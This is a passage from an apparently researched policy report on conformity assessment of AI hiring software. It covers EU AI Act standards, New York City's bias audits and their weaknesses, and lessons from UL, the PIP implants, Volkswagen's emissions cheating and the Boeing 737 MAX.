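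From that moment, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to conform to the requirements the standard covers. Suppose a cited standard told providers to compare error rates between men and women in a particular way. If a provider did so and met the standard's other conditions, an authority would have to show that the software broke the law anyway. A provider that used its own method would have to persuade the authority that the method was good enough, which gives cautious providers a strong reason to follow the standard even though it is voluntary.

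So far, the presumption of conformity is available for only one requirement, the quality management system that providers of high-risk AI must have under Article 17 of the Act. The standard EN 18286 covers it. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates the standard's approval to June 2026, and it was on sale by the end of July. The presumption began only when the Commission cited the standard on 14 October, which Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records. A recruitment company can therefore rely on EN 18286 for its procedures and records, but it still has to justify its own choices on data, accuracy and human oversight.

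An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give this presumption. The Commission found the standard unsuitable for Article 17 because its definition of risk and its overall purpose differ from the Act's. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 ties risk to the company's own AI objectives.

The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards suggests that a good AI standard would contain requirements that leave no room for arbitrary choices and tests that other people can repeat. Under the checklist, requirements should also concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. A quality management standard fits this criterion poorly, but Article 17 itself is about the company. The product standards, which would specify how to test for bias or accuracy, are still missing.

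### Missed deadlines and new dates

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline. A revised request in June 2025 extended it to August 2025, which they also missed, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). At the time of that update, the standards other than EN 18286 were still in development.

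In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each should cover.

The high-risk rules for listed uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Without standards, thousands of providers would have had to guess what the authorities would accept. The EU postponed the rules by 16 months for listed uses and by 12 months for regulated products. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

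Providers gain time to prepare, but people who apply for jobs before December 2027 lose the protection they would have had. The postponement also gives companies whose experts sit on the committee an incentive to delay its work, because they have to comply later if the committee is late. Technical disagreement could easily explain the delay, however, and the incentive does not show that anyone slowed the work.

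If standards are still missing in December 2027, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it said it had no plans to do so, though it might publish guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that did not satisfy the Act.

General-purpose models, such as the language model that may be part of the warehouse software, have separate rules. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested standards for these models. It points their developers to a code of practice, but following the code gives no presumption of conformity.

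### When a new version needs a new assessment

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". A change made after the system goes on sale is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

A new colour scheme for the warehouse software is not a substantial modification. If the company starts to sell the same software for choosing which employees to dismiss, it has changed the purpose and must assess the software again. Retraining is harder to judge. Suppose the company retrains the ranking model on this year's applications, and the gap between men and women grows. If the original documentation did not provide for retraining, this is probably a substantial modification, because the gap bears on the requirements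 for data and accuracy. If the company had described the retraining in advance, set limits on how far the results could move, and stayed within them, it would not need a new assessment.

Planning changes in advance makes sense for software that changes every few weeks, but it also gives companies a reason to write broad plans. "We will retrain the model periodically to maintain performance" could cover almost any change. For recruitment software, the provider writes the plan, decides whether a change falls within it, and carries out any new assessment, so an outsider may never see a doubtful decision. A notified body would at least have examined the plan for a biometric system.

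The rule is still stricter than the one for management-system certificates, whose holders need not report a new model version. It also applies to customers, so an employer that substantially modifies the software becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties if the software remains high-risk. The definition of substantial modification does not depend on who causes the change, so a company whose software runs on another firm's language model should find out what happens when that firm replaces the model.

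The 2024 Act exempts most systems already on the market when its high-risk rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore still legally use screening software without a CE mark in 2028.

### Who should decide what counts as fair?

Engineers can work out how thick a lift cable must be, but for the warehouse software someone has to decide how large a difference between men and women is tolerable, which is also a question about equal treatment. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that defining ethical values and fundamental rights should not be left to standards bodies. BEUC wants EU legislation to be substantive enough that the people writing standards do not have to make such choices.

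CEN and CENELEC set up the committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory argues in *Bias baked in* (2025) that large technology companies dominate AI standard-setting and outnumber independent experts and civil society. It found that corporate interests accounted for 56% of experts in the national standards body working on AI in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands (Euronews, 2025).

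The Commission responded by citing a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025. According to its results, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the committee's experts. Both findings could be true, since one concerns three national bodies and the other the European committee. The "independents" might include consultants with corporate clients, but outsiders cannot check because the results are on a platform that only participants can use. The Commission said that it had no official figures on how many experts came from industry, and that the membership list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

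In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. The court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in *James Elliott Construction* (2016), and held in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) that there was an overriding public interest in free access to the standards at issue. The group argued that if the standards are law, the public should know who writes them. It asked for the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working papers.

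The Commission refused to release the drafts and minutes. It argued that the 2024 judgment does not cover them, because a draft is not law until the Commission cites it, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies. The Commission also declined to apply to the committee the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It said those rules would exclude companies that make AI, whose expertise the committee needs.

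This last argument is a strong reason not to ban people with conflicts of interest, but a weak reason not to name them, since JTC 21 could publish an expert's employer and still let the expert take part. The argument about drafts is probably right about the 2024 judgment, but by the time a standard becomes law, the public can no longer influence it. The public enquiry lets people influence the standard earlier, but doesn't show them who proposed which clause or what the committee rejected.

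The Commission has a stronger argument when it points to the checks on the finished standards. Its officials attend the meetings as observers and review every standard before citing it. Afterwards, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission can withdraw the citation. Consumer, trade union, environmental and small-business organisations also take part with EU funding. An expert from the small-business organisation leads the working group on the quality management standard, and a trade union representative has chaired the task group on inclusiveness from the start. The Commission concedes that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process. It also says it cannot interfere in a standard's technical content if the standard follows the procedure and matches the law, so a questionable choice of fairness test might pass its review.

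More openness would not prevent a standard from leaving decisions about fairness to companies. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 and had earlier led the work on VDE's label, acknowledged that standards bodies tend to focus on process, which makes it harder to enforce a particular outcome. A CE mark, he said, would not guarantee that a system is free of bias. If a standard requires the warehouse software's maker only to choose a fairness metric and justify a limit, the committee has left the company to decide what is fair, and the company publishes even less about its reasoning than JTC 21 does. The Act's wording leaves these choices open, and people who object to committees making them should want the legislature or a public authority to do so instead.

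The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the summary of her decision, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews their work meaningfully, and that it is trying to involve more of civil society. But she stressed that transparency matters in any procedure for designing measures so important to EU law, and suggested ways for the Commission to encourage it. She made her suggestions public two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). They do not bind the Commission, which can itself only press CEN and CENELEC unless the law gives it more power over them.

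That law may soon change. On 7 October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation on European standardisation to replace the 2012 one, which sets out the Commission's present powers to request, review and reject standards. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes the aims as faster standards and more representation for smaller companies. A small recruitment-software firm might gain more influence in the committee, but the people its software ranks would still depend mainly on trade unions and equality organisations to represent them.

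## New York City's bias audit for hiring software

Under the EU's AI Act, the maker of the warehouse software will assess it itself, and applicants will see little of the result. New York City has required an outside audit since July 2023, when it began to enforce Local Law 144 of 2021. The law bars employers and employment agencies from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

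The law makes employers responsible for the audit because the city has little power over software companies based elsewhere. Most employers lease these tools from vendors, and a vendor may commission an audit that its customers can use, but the employer remains responsible. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says in its guidance *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that employers must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Violations carry penalties of 500 to 1,500 dollars a day.

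### The impact ratio

The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The audit must give these figures by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Suppose the warehouse software screens 400 applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
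|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 100 | 45 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 100 | 45 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 100 | 36 | 36% | 0.72 |

The software selects 47.5% of all men and 40.5% of all women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.85. The ratio for Black applicants is also 0.85. Only the results for groups that combine sex and race show how much worse Black women do.

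US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish the 0.72 and keep using the software without breaking this law. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined 116 audits, all they could find up to early November 2024, and 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8.

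Other laws still prohibit discrimination, so a rejected applicant might use a published impact ratio of 0.72 as evidence in court. Illinois went further than New York City in one respect in January 2026, when its human rights law began to expressly prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). In New York City, an applicant who dislikes a tool's figures can decline to apply, but the employer need not offer a human alternative unless another law requires one.

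Some people have wrongly assumed that audited software has passed a test for bias. Early news reports said the law required companies to prove that their software was free of bias. One auditor said that tools had "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown.

Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do so, the impact ratio is 1. But the ten highest scores could all belong to men, and a recruiter who opens only the top ten CVs would then see none from women.

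### Auditing a tool before anyone has used it

The audit must take place before the employer uses the tool, but the calculation requires data on people the tool has already assessed. The city's rules therefore let an employer using a tool for the first time rely on an audit based on other employers' applicants. After that, it may rely on pooled data only if it has given the auditor its own. The other employers don't have to be hiring for similar jobs, so a warehouse could rely on results for bank clerks.

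If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, which is the only option for a completely new tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has not defined statistical significance or set requirements for test data. The published summary must explain where the data came from.

A small employer can have too little data for a reliable ratio. If a tool selects five of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.8, and rejecting one more woman would reduce it to 0.6. Pooling data from several employers reduces this problem but can hide what happens at a particular company. Employers choose different cut-off scores, so a tool could select men and women at the same rate where half the applicants advance but at different rates where only 5% do. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't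 tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. Reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies appeared to share some underlying results, which pooling might explain.

Test data can be worse. Auditors used it in 16% of the 44 reports that contained the 116 audits, and in some cases they gave imaginary applicants scores from a random number generator. Random scores will usually be similar for every group, however the tool scores real people.

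Historical data also has gaps because applicants often do not state their race or sex, and the rules forbid auditors to infer them. The auditor must report how many such applicants there were but leaves them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants were selected and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

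*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

Suppose the software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and another 50 applicants did not give their sex. If those 50 were all women and the software rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 40/150, or 26.7%, and their impact ratio would be 0.53 instead of 0.8. If the software selected all 50 women, the ratio would be 1.2.

In audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this calculation. The researchers acknowledge that this is an extreme case, because the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

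Auditors have considerable freedom even with good data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave them to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer may also restrict the data to certain periods if it discloses this. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio exceeded 1, which should be impossible when the most selected group is the comparison. This was usually because auditors had interpreted the choice of comparison group differently, although the ratio's definition seems clear.

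### How many employers have published an audit?

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

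The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The researchers also added employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot study, which probably raised the count. But the students didn't submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

Wright and colleagues do not conclude that the employers without a published audit broke the law. Such an employer might not use hiring software, might have decided that the law does not cover its software, or might have an unpublished audit. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to.

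The later search by Gerchick and colleagues took hundreds of hours and found audits posted by only 31 organisations, including some vendors. Of the 25 audit reports from 2023, only 13 had a counterpart for 2024, although an audit is valid for one year. An employer that had stopped using its tool would not need a new audit. Some employers or auditors had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, so readers could no longer compare the two.

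### Three explanations for the low count

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The Cornell team wrote to employers in its sample, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Another company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. In that case the law changed what the employer did, but a count of audits would miss the change.

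Employers can easily fall outside the law because of how it defines a covered tool. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight in a decision, and an interview and references 30% each, needs an audit. If it lowers the score's weight to 30% and raises the other two to 35%, it no longer needs one, although the model is the same. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) found evidence that vendors had lobbied for narrower definitions while the city was writing the rules. Civil society groups had asked the city to remove the test of whether a tool "substantially assists" a decision, but the city kept it.

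The third explanation is that enforcement has depended on complaints. An applicant who sees no notice cannot know whether the employer uses a covered tool, and so has little basis for a complaint. Employers may also risk more by publishing an audit than by not publishing one. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum penalty at 547,500 dollars a year, or 1,500 dollars a day, whereas a discrimination case can cost much more.

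If most employers are outside the narrow definition, stricter enforcement would produce few new audits, and the city would have to change the definition to get more. If many are covered but have decided they are not, inspections would help. The 23 replies can't show which explanation is right, because nobody checked them and most employers did not answer. The department could ask a random sample of employers which software they use and how much weight they give its output.

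### The Comptroller's review and what followed

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

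The department checked 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, some involving the auditors' independence and data. The department did not use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office. Because all 32 companies had published audits, the comparison shows how carefully the department read them, but not how many employers lacked a required audit.

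The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to improve how it handles complaints, monitor the annual audits and seek technical advice. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the problems the Comptroller had identified. Its lack of evidence is therefore not very reassuring. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that it could do so and rarely did.

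Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. DLA Piper advises employers. Both firms could gain business if employers expect tougher enforcement.

Sam Levine became the department's commissioner around the start of 2026, after leading consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division at the department, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The city does not appear to have announced any fine under Local Law 144 or amended its definition. A new law, the New York City Council's *A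 Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), requires research into how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not change private employers' duties.

### Did the law create an audit practice?

Supporters can reply that a count of published audits doesn't measure what the law started. Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 practitioners and experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Most of the auditors liked the law's intentions but did not think it particularly effective. One compared it to the first pancake in the pan, which is always bad but without which "none of the other pancakes would be better".

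A small market for audits developed. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 organisations that had audited tools from 22 vendors. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their company built to automate the audits. Some vendors published audits although the law did not require them to. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the work had led clients to record in one document what AI they used.

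The quality of these audits is uncertain. The city does not approve auditors, and the employer or vendor usually chooses and pays them. Some employers had another department do the audit, even though the city's guidance says that a company's own employees are not independent. Auditors struggled to get data from vendors, and some inferred applicants' race from their names, which is banned. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half the population is. One auditor said that anyone acting in bad faith could easily pick the rows of data that gave "stellar results".

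The best evidence for the supporters' argument is that outsiders could discover many of these faults. Holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates mostly publish only the outcome of their audits, while New York's employers must publish selection rates, impact ratios and the source of the data. Gerchick and colleagues used these disclosures to find the random scores and recalculate the ratios for missing applicants. They recommend that future laws require employers to keep old audits online and to send every audit, with the tool's version number, to the enforcing agency for a public archive. The agency could then see which employers had missed a year, and researchers could check whether a tool's ratios had improved after its vendor changed it.

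## How certification worked and failed for electrical goods, implants, cars and aircraft

New York's bias audits are only a few years old, but certifiers have evaluated physical products for more than a century. American fire insurers began paying for tests of electrical goods in the 1890s, and the laboratory they backed, Underwriters Laboratories (UL), became a worldwide success. Certification failed badly for French breast implants, Volkswagen diesel cars and the Boeing 737 MAX, which all had official approval while they were doing harm.

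### Fire insurers and the UL label

In 1893 Chicago held a world's fair in buildings of plaster and jute, with miles of new electrical wiring close to the walls. Fire insurers considered refusing to cover it. Underwriters Laboratories' authorised history, *Engineering Progress* (2016), describes how the insurers brought in William Merrill, a young electrical engineer from Boston, to inspect the wiring and exhibits. They then insured the fair, at least partly because of his inspections.

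The next year Merrill opened a laboratory above a Chicago fire station. He had $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional insurers' organisations, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. In his first official test, he examined an asbestos paper that its maker called fireproof and non-absorbent. He found that it was fireproof but absorbed moisture and was not an insulator. In 1895 the laboratory completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, or $40 a test.

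Insurers had good reason to want honest test results, because they had to pay for the damage when a faulty switch burned down a building. A lenient laboratory would have cost them far more in claims than they saved on testing.

UL introduced its label in 1906. No general law required it, but insurers used the label when they assessed risks, so it helped makers sell their goods. The National Fire Protection Association built UL's test results into its fire-safety codes. UL issued 50 million labels a year in 1915 and 50 million a month by 1923.

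A maker that wanted the label sent UL a description of the product and as many samples as UL asked for. Testing took ten days to six months. The main hazards, such as fire and electric shock, were familiar, and engineers could reproduce them in a laboratory. They exposed roofing to flames and artificial hurricanes, and heated and dropped safes. UL developed minimum standards for each type of product by testing similar products many times. About half of the products passed. UL took pride in not acting as a consultant to makers whose products had failed. ISO/IEC 42006 now also forbids certification bodies from advising their AI clients.

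A factory may change how it makes a product after a sample passes, so UL's inspectors checked the first batch against a handbook for that product and kept visiting the factory. UL also retested products at least once a year. These checks gave UL a fair chance of finding out if a maker switched to cheaper wire after the first test.

In 1917 UL separated its finances from the insurers' national board. Manufacturers paid for the tests, as they do in most certification today, but they paid the same whether the product passed or failed. Insurers also kept some control over the results, because councils of outside experts, many of them prominent insurance underwriters, had to approve the laboratory's findings. If electric irons with the label had kept starting fires, insurers would have seen it in their claims and stopped relying on the label.

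UL's tests could only find the hazards they were designed to find. UL and other fire experts helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools because it resists fire, but inhaling it later proved deadly. The fire tests were accurate, but they did not cover lung damage.

*Engineering Progress* credits UL with preventing "untold thousands of injuries and deaths" but gives no figures. Its account of how the tests affected products is more convincing. After UL criticised some of the standard fire sprinklers in an early report, their manufacturers began making the improvements UL had indicated.

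### PIP's silicone and the auditor of its quality system

Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017) explains that the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with low-grade industrial silicone instead of medical silicone. EU law required a notified body to take part in approving such implants, as the AI Act now does for some biometric systems. PIP appointed and paid TÜV Rheinland, a German company separate from TÜV SÜD, as its notified body.

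TÜV Rheinland's job was to audit PIP's quality system, but PIP's procedures could specify the approved silicone while its workers used another. To catch this, an auditor would have had to test an implant or compare PIP's purchases of approved silicone with the number of implants it made. TÜV missed the fraud, which French authorities discovered in 2010.

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP had become insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown TÜV that the company was not using approved silicone.

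Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what EU law had required TÜV to do. The EU court's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (February 2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.

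This leaves a gap, because an auditor who sees only what the manufacturer chooses to show is unlikely to find evidence of fraud. Someone else has to notice first, such as a surgeon who removes a ruptured implant. The court was only interpreting the law as it stood, and certifiers would charge much more if they had to read every client's accounts, but comparing a few invoices with production figures would have cost little.

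The court also held that notified bodies take part to protect patients. It left national courts to decide whether a patient could hold a notified body liable (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Defective medical devices*). The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In France, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV in 2015, but the country's highest court overturned that judgment in 2018, and the Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021. TÜV maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

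The 2017 ruling created uncertainty about whether notified bodies needed to make unannounced visits at all, according to Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections*. The EU's new medical device regulation, adopted that April, settled the question by requiring notified bodies to visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and test samples of the manufacturers' products. A manufacturer can no longer prepare for every visit, but a fraud could still go on for several years before the first unannounced visit.

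### Volkswagen's software and the emissions test

In the United States, a carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a model. Carmakers pay fees to the agency, but it is part of the government and they cannot switch to a more lenient certifier.

The procedure relies heavily on the carmaker, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018). The company tests its own cars on standard driving cycles and sends the results to the EPA, which repeats the tests on some cars in its laboratory. The company must also disclose any part of the design, including software, that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and adjusts the emission controls in response.

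In the main test, a car runs on rollers for 1,874 seconds at speeds set by regulation. Every car follows the same routine, so the results are repeatable, which was also one of the strengths of UL's tests. But software can easily recognise a published routine. Volkswagen's software recognised the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the EPA violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

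Volkswagen equipped nearly half a million American cars with software that turned the emission controls fully on during a test (Yacobucci, 2015, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*). In normal driving, the software made the controls less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

The EPA could test the cars freely, but it did not know about the software because Volkswagen had not disclosed it. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem in 2014 by testing diesel cars in use, in a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. The council alerted the EPA, which formally accused Volkswagen in September 2015.

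The EPA said it missed the fraud because diesel cars were a very small part of the market and did not seem to need special attention, because Volkswagen had hidden the software, and because the agency's own checks followed the standard test cycles. Outside experts told the inspector general's staff that there had been no clear warning sign. They had also assumed that the risk of heavy penalties and a ruined reputation would deter companies from cheating.

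This defence is only partly convincing. The EPA had brought six cases over such devices since 1973, including one in 1974 over two undisclosed devices in about 25,000 Volkswagens. It therefore knew that carmakers sometimes failed to disclose these devices, but it still relied on carmakers to report them. The inspector general's office did not examine how good the EPA's controls were before 2015, so its report does not settle whether the agency should have caught Volkswagen sooner.

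By January 2017 Volkswagen had incurred $4.3 billion in civil and criminal penalties in the US Justice Department's case, and prosecutors had indicted six of its executives and employees. The EPA also changed how it tests cars, telling manufacturers that it might test any car under any conditions drivers could reasonably expect to meet. It now varies the standard test cycles, adds new ones and measures emissions on the road with portable equipment. It found defeat devices at other companies with such tests. In January 2017, for example, it accused Fiat Chrysler of using one in diesel Jeeps and pickup trucks.

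The EPA kept the standard cycles as well. Carmakers need to know in advance what their cars must achieve, and fixed tests allow fair comparisons between models. The unpredictable tests check that a car behaves the same way when its software cannot detect the test.

### The 737 MAX and the change the regulator did not review

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines than earlier 737s had, and their position made the plane less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. The plane had two sensors measuring its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

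In October 2018, false readings from a sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed into the sea. In March 2019, the same kind of fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crashes killed 346 people.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had certified the plane in March 2017. It had delegated much of the work to "authorized representatives", Boeing employees who check designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing continues to pay them. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 42 employees for about 1,500 representatives, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*.

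The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, traces several missed chances to deal with the danger:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds.
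- In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. One of the authorized representatives agreed.
- In 2015 a representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could cause trouble. Boeing kept the single-sensor design.
- In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the plane's tail surface at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

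The redesign should have led to a new FAA safety review. But Boeing did not submit certification documents for the change, even though it significantly increased the software's ability to lower the nose (AIN, *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA*, 2020). The FAA had at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself, but late in the process it handed final approval back to Boeing, according to Insurance Journal (2020). FAA certification engineers first examined MCAS in detail after the Lion Air crash. Boeing was still working on new software, planned for April 2019, when the second plane crashed.

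Some evidence supports blaming these failures on delegation. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The committee's staff also found four cases in which representatives failed to act in the FAA's interests, although not all of these broke the agency's rules. An international review panel concluded that the FAA had delegated too much and had never evaluated MCAS as a complete function, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*.

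But the FAA's own engineers could also have approved MCAS if they had seen only the description of the weaker version. More FAA staff would have helped only if Boeing had told them about the redesign or they had asked. The FAA lost its best opportunity to ask when it gave up its own review of MCAS.

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. This is more troubling than a violation would have been, because a company could follow the same process again with the same result. The OIG also concluded that Boeing's representatives were not independent enough because of how the company had organised them.

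The FAA had already published a plan in May 2020 to improve its certification process (FAA, *737 MAX Timeline*, 2020). That December Congress passed a law requiring aircraft makers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and giving the agency more control over company staff who act on its behalf. The FAA also accepted all 14 of the watchdog's recommendations, but the federal inspectors general's shared website still lists two as open. One is to update the rule for certifying changed designs so that it deals properly with new technology. MCAS was a change of this kind, a new function in an aircraft design from the 1960s.

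### What the success had and the failures lacked

| Condition | UL label | PIP implants | Volkswagen diesels | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maker did not pay the assessors | Only in the early years, when insurers gave support | No | Mostly, since the EPA is a public agency that also charges fees | No, for the Boeing staff who acted for the FAA |
| The certifier examined the actual product | Yes, in the laboratory and the factory | It had no general duty to | Yes, but only some cars | Not the redesigned MCAS, until after the first crash |
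| The tests showed how the product behaved in use | Yes, for known hazards such as fire | The audit covered procedures | No, because the software recognised the test | No, and Boeing did not pass on the worrying simulator result |
| Someone checked for changes after the first assessment | Yes, through factory visits and yearly tests | Not well enough to notice the silicone | Yes, but fixed tests could not reveal the software | No, because Boeing did not report the redesign properly |
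| People who would bear the losses had a say in the result | Yes, insurers sat on the councils | No | No | No |

The first row does not separate the success from the failures. Makers paid both UL and TÜV Rheinland, and Volkswagen deceived a government agency that it could not have swapped for another. Payment can still influence a certifier, but UL had protection that TÜV lacked, because insurers would lose money if its label became unreliable.

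It is also not enough for the assessor to be independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns against companies "checking their own homework", citing the record of this approach in other industries. The 737 MAX fits that warning, but TÜV and the EPA were independent and still missed the problem. They needed to examine something the manufacturer could not prepare in advance, such as the silicone in a finished implant or a car's exhaust on an ordinary road.

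These four cases are not enough to prove which conditions matter most. The three failures are famous because they were so severe, and UL's methods did not prevent the harm from asbestos. The later reforms are better evidence, since each changed one part of a scheme and left much of the rest in place. When the EPA added road tests, it caught companies that the standard cycles had missed. There is no comparable result yet for surprise visits to implant makers or for the new rules on delegation.

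Despite the failures, flying has become much safer under certification. The House committee's staff called it extraordinary that two new planes of the same model had crashed within five months, given the "significant advances in aviation safety over the last two decades". The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General strongly criticized the FAA's handling of the 737 MAX, but also said that the agency had historically had an excellent safety record.

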